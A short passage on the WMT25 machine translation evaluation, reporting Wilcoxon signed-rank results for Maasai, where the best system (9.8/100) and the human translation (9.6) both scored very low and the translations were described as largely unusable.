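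WMT25 used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on these human scores. For Maasai, the best system averaged 9.8 points out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. The difference was statistically significant, although Kocmi and colleagues describe the translations into Maasai as largely unusable.
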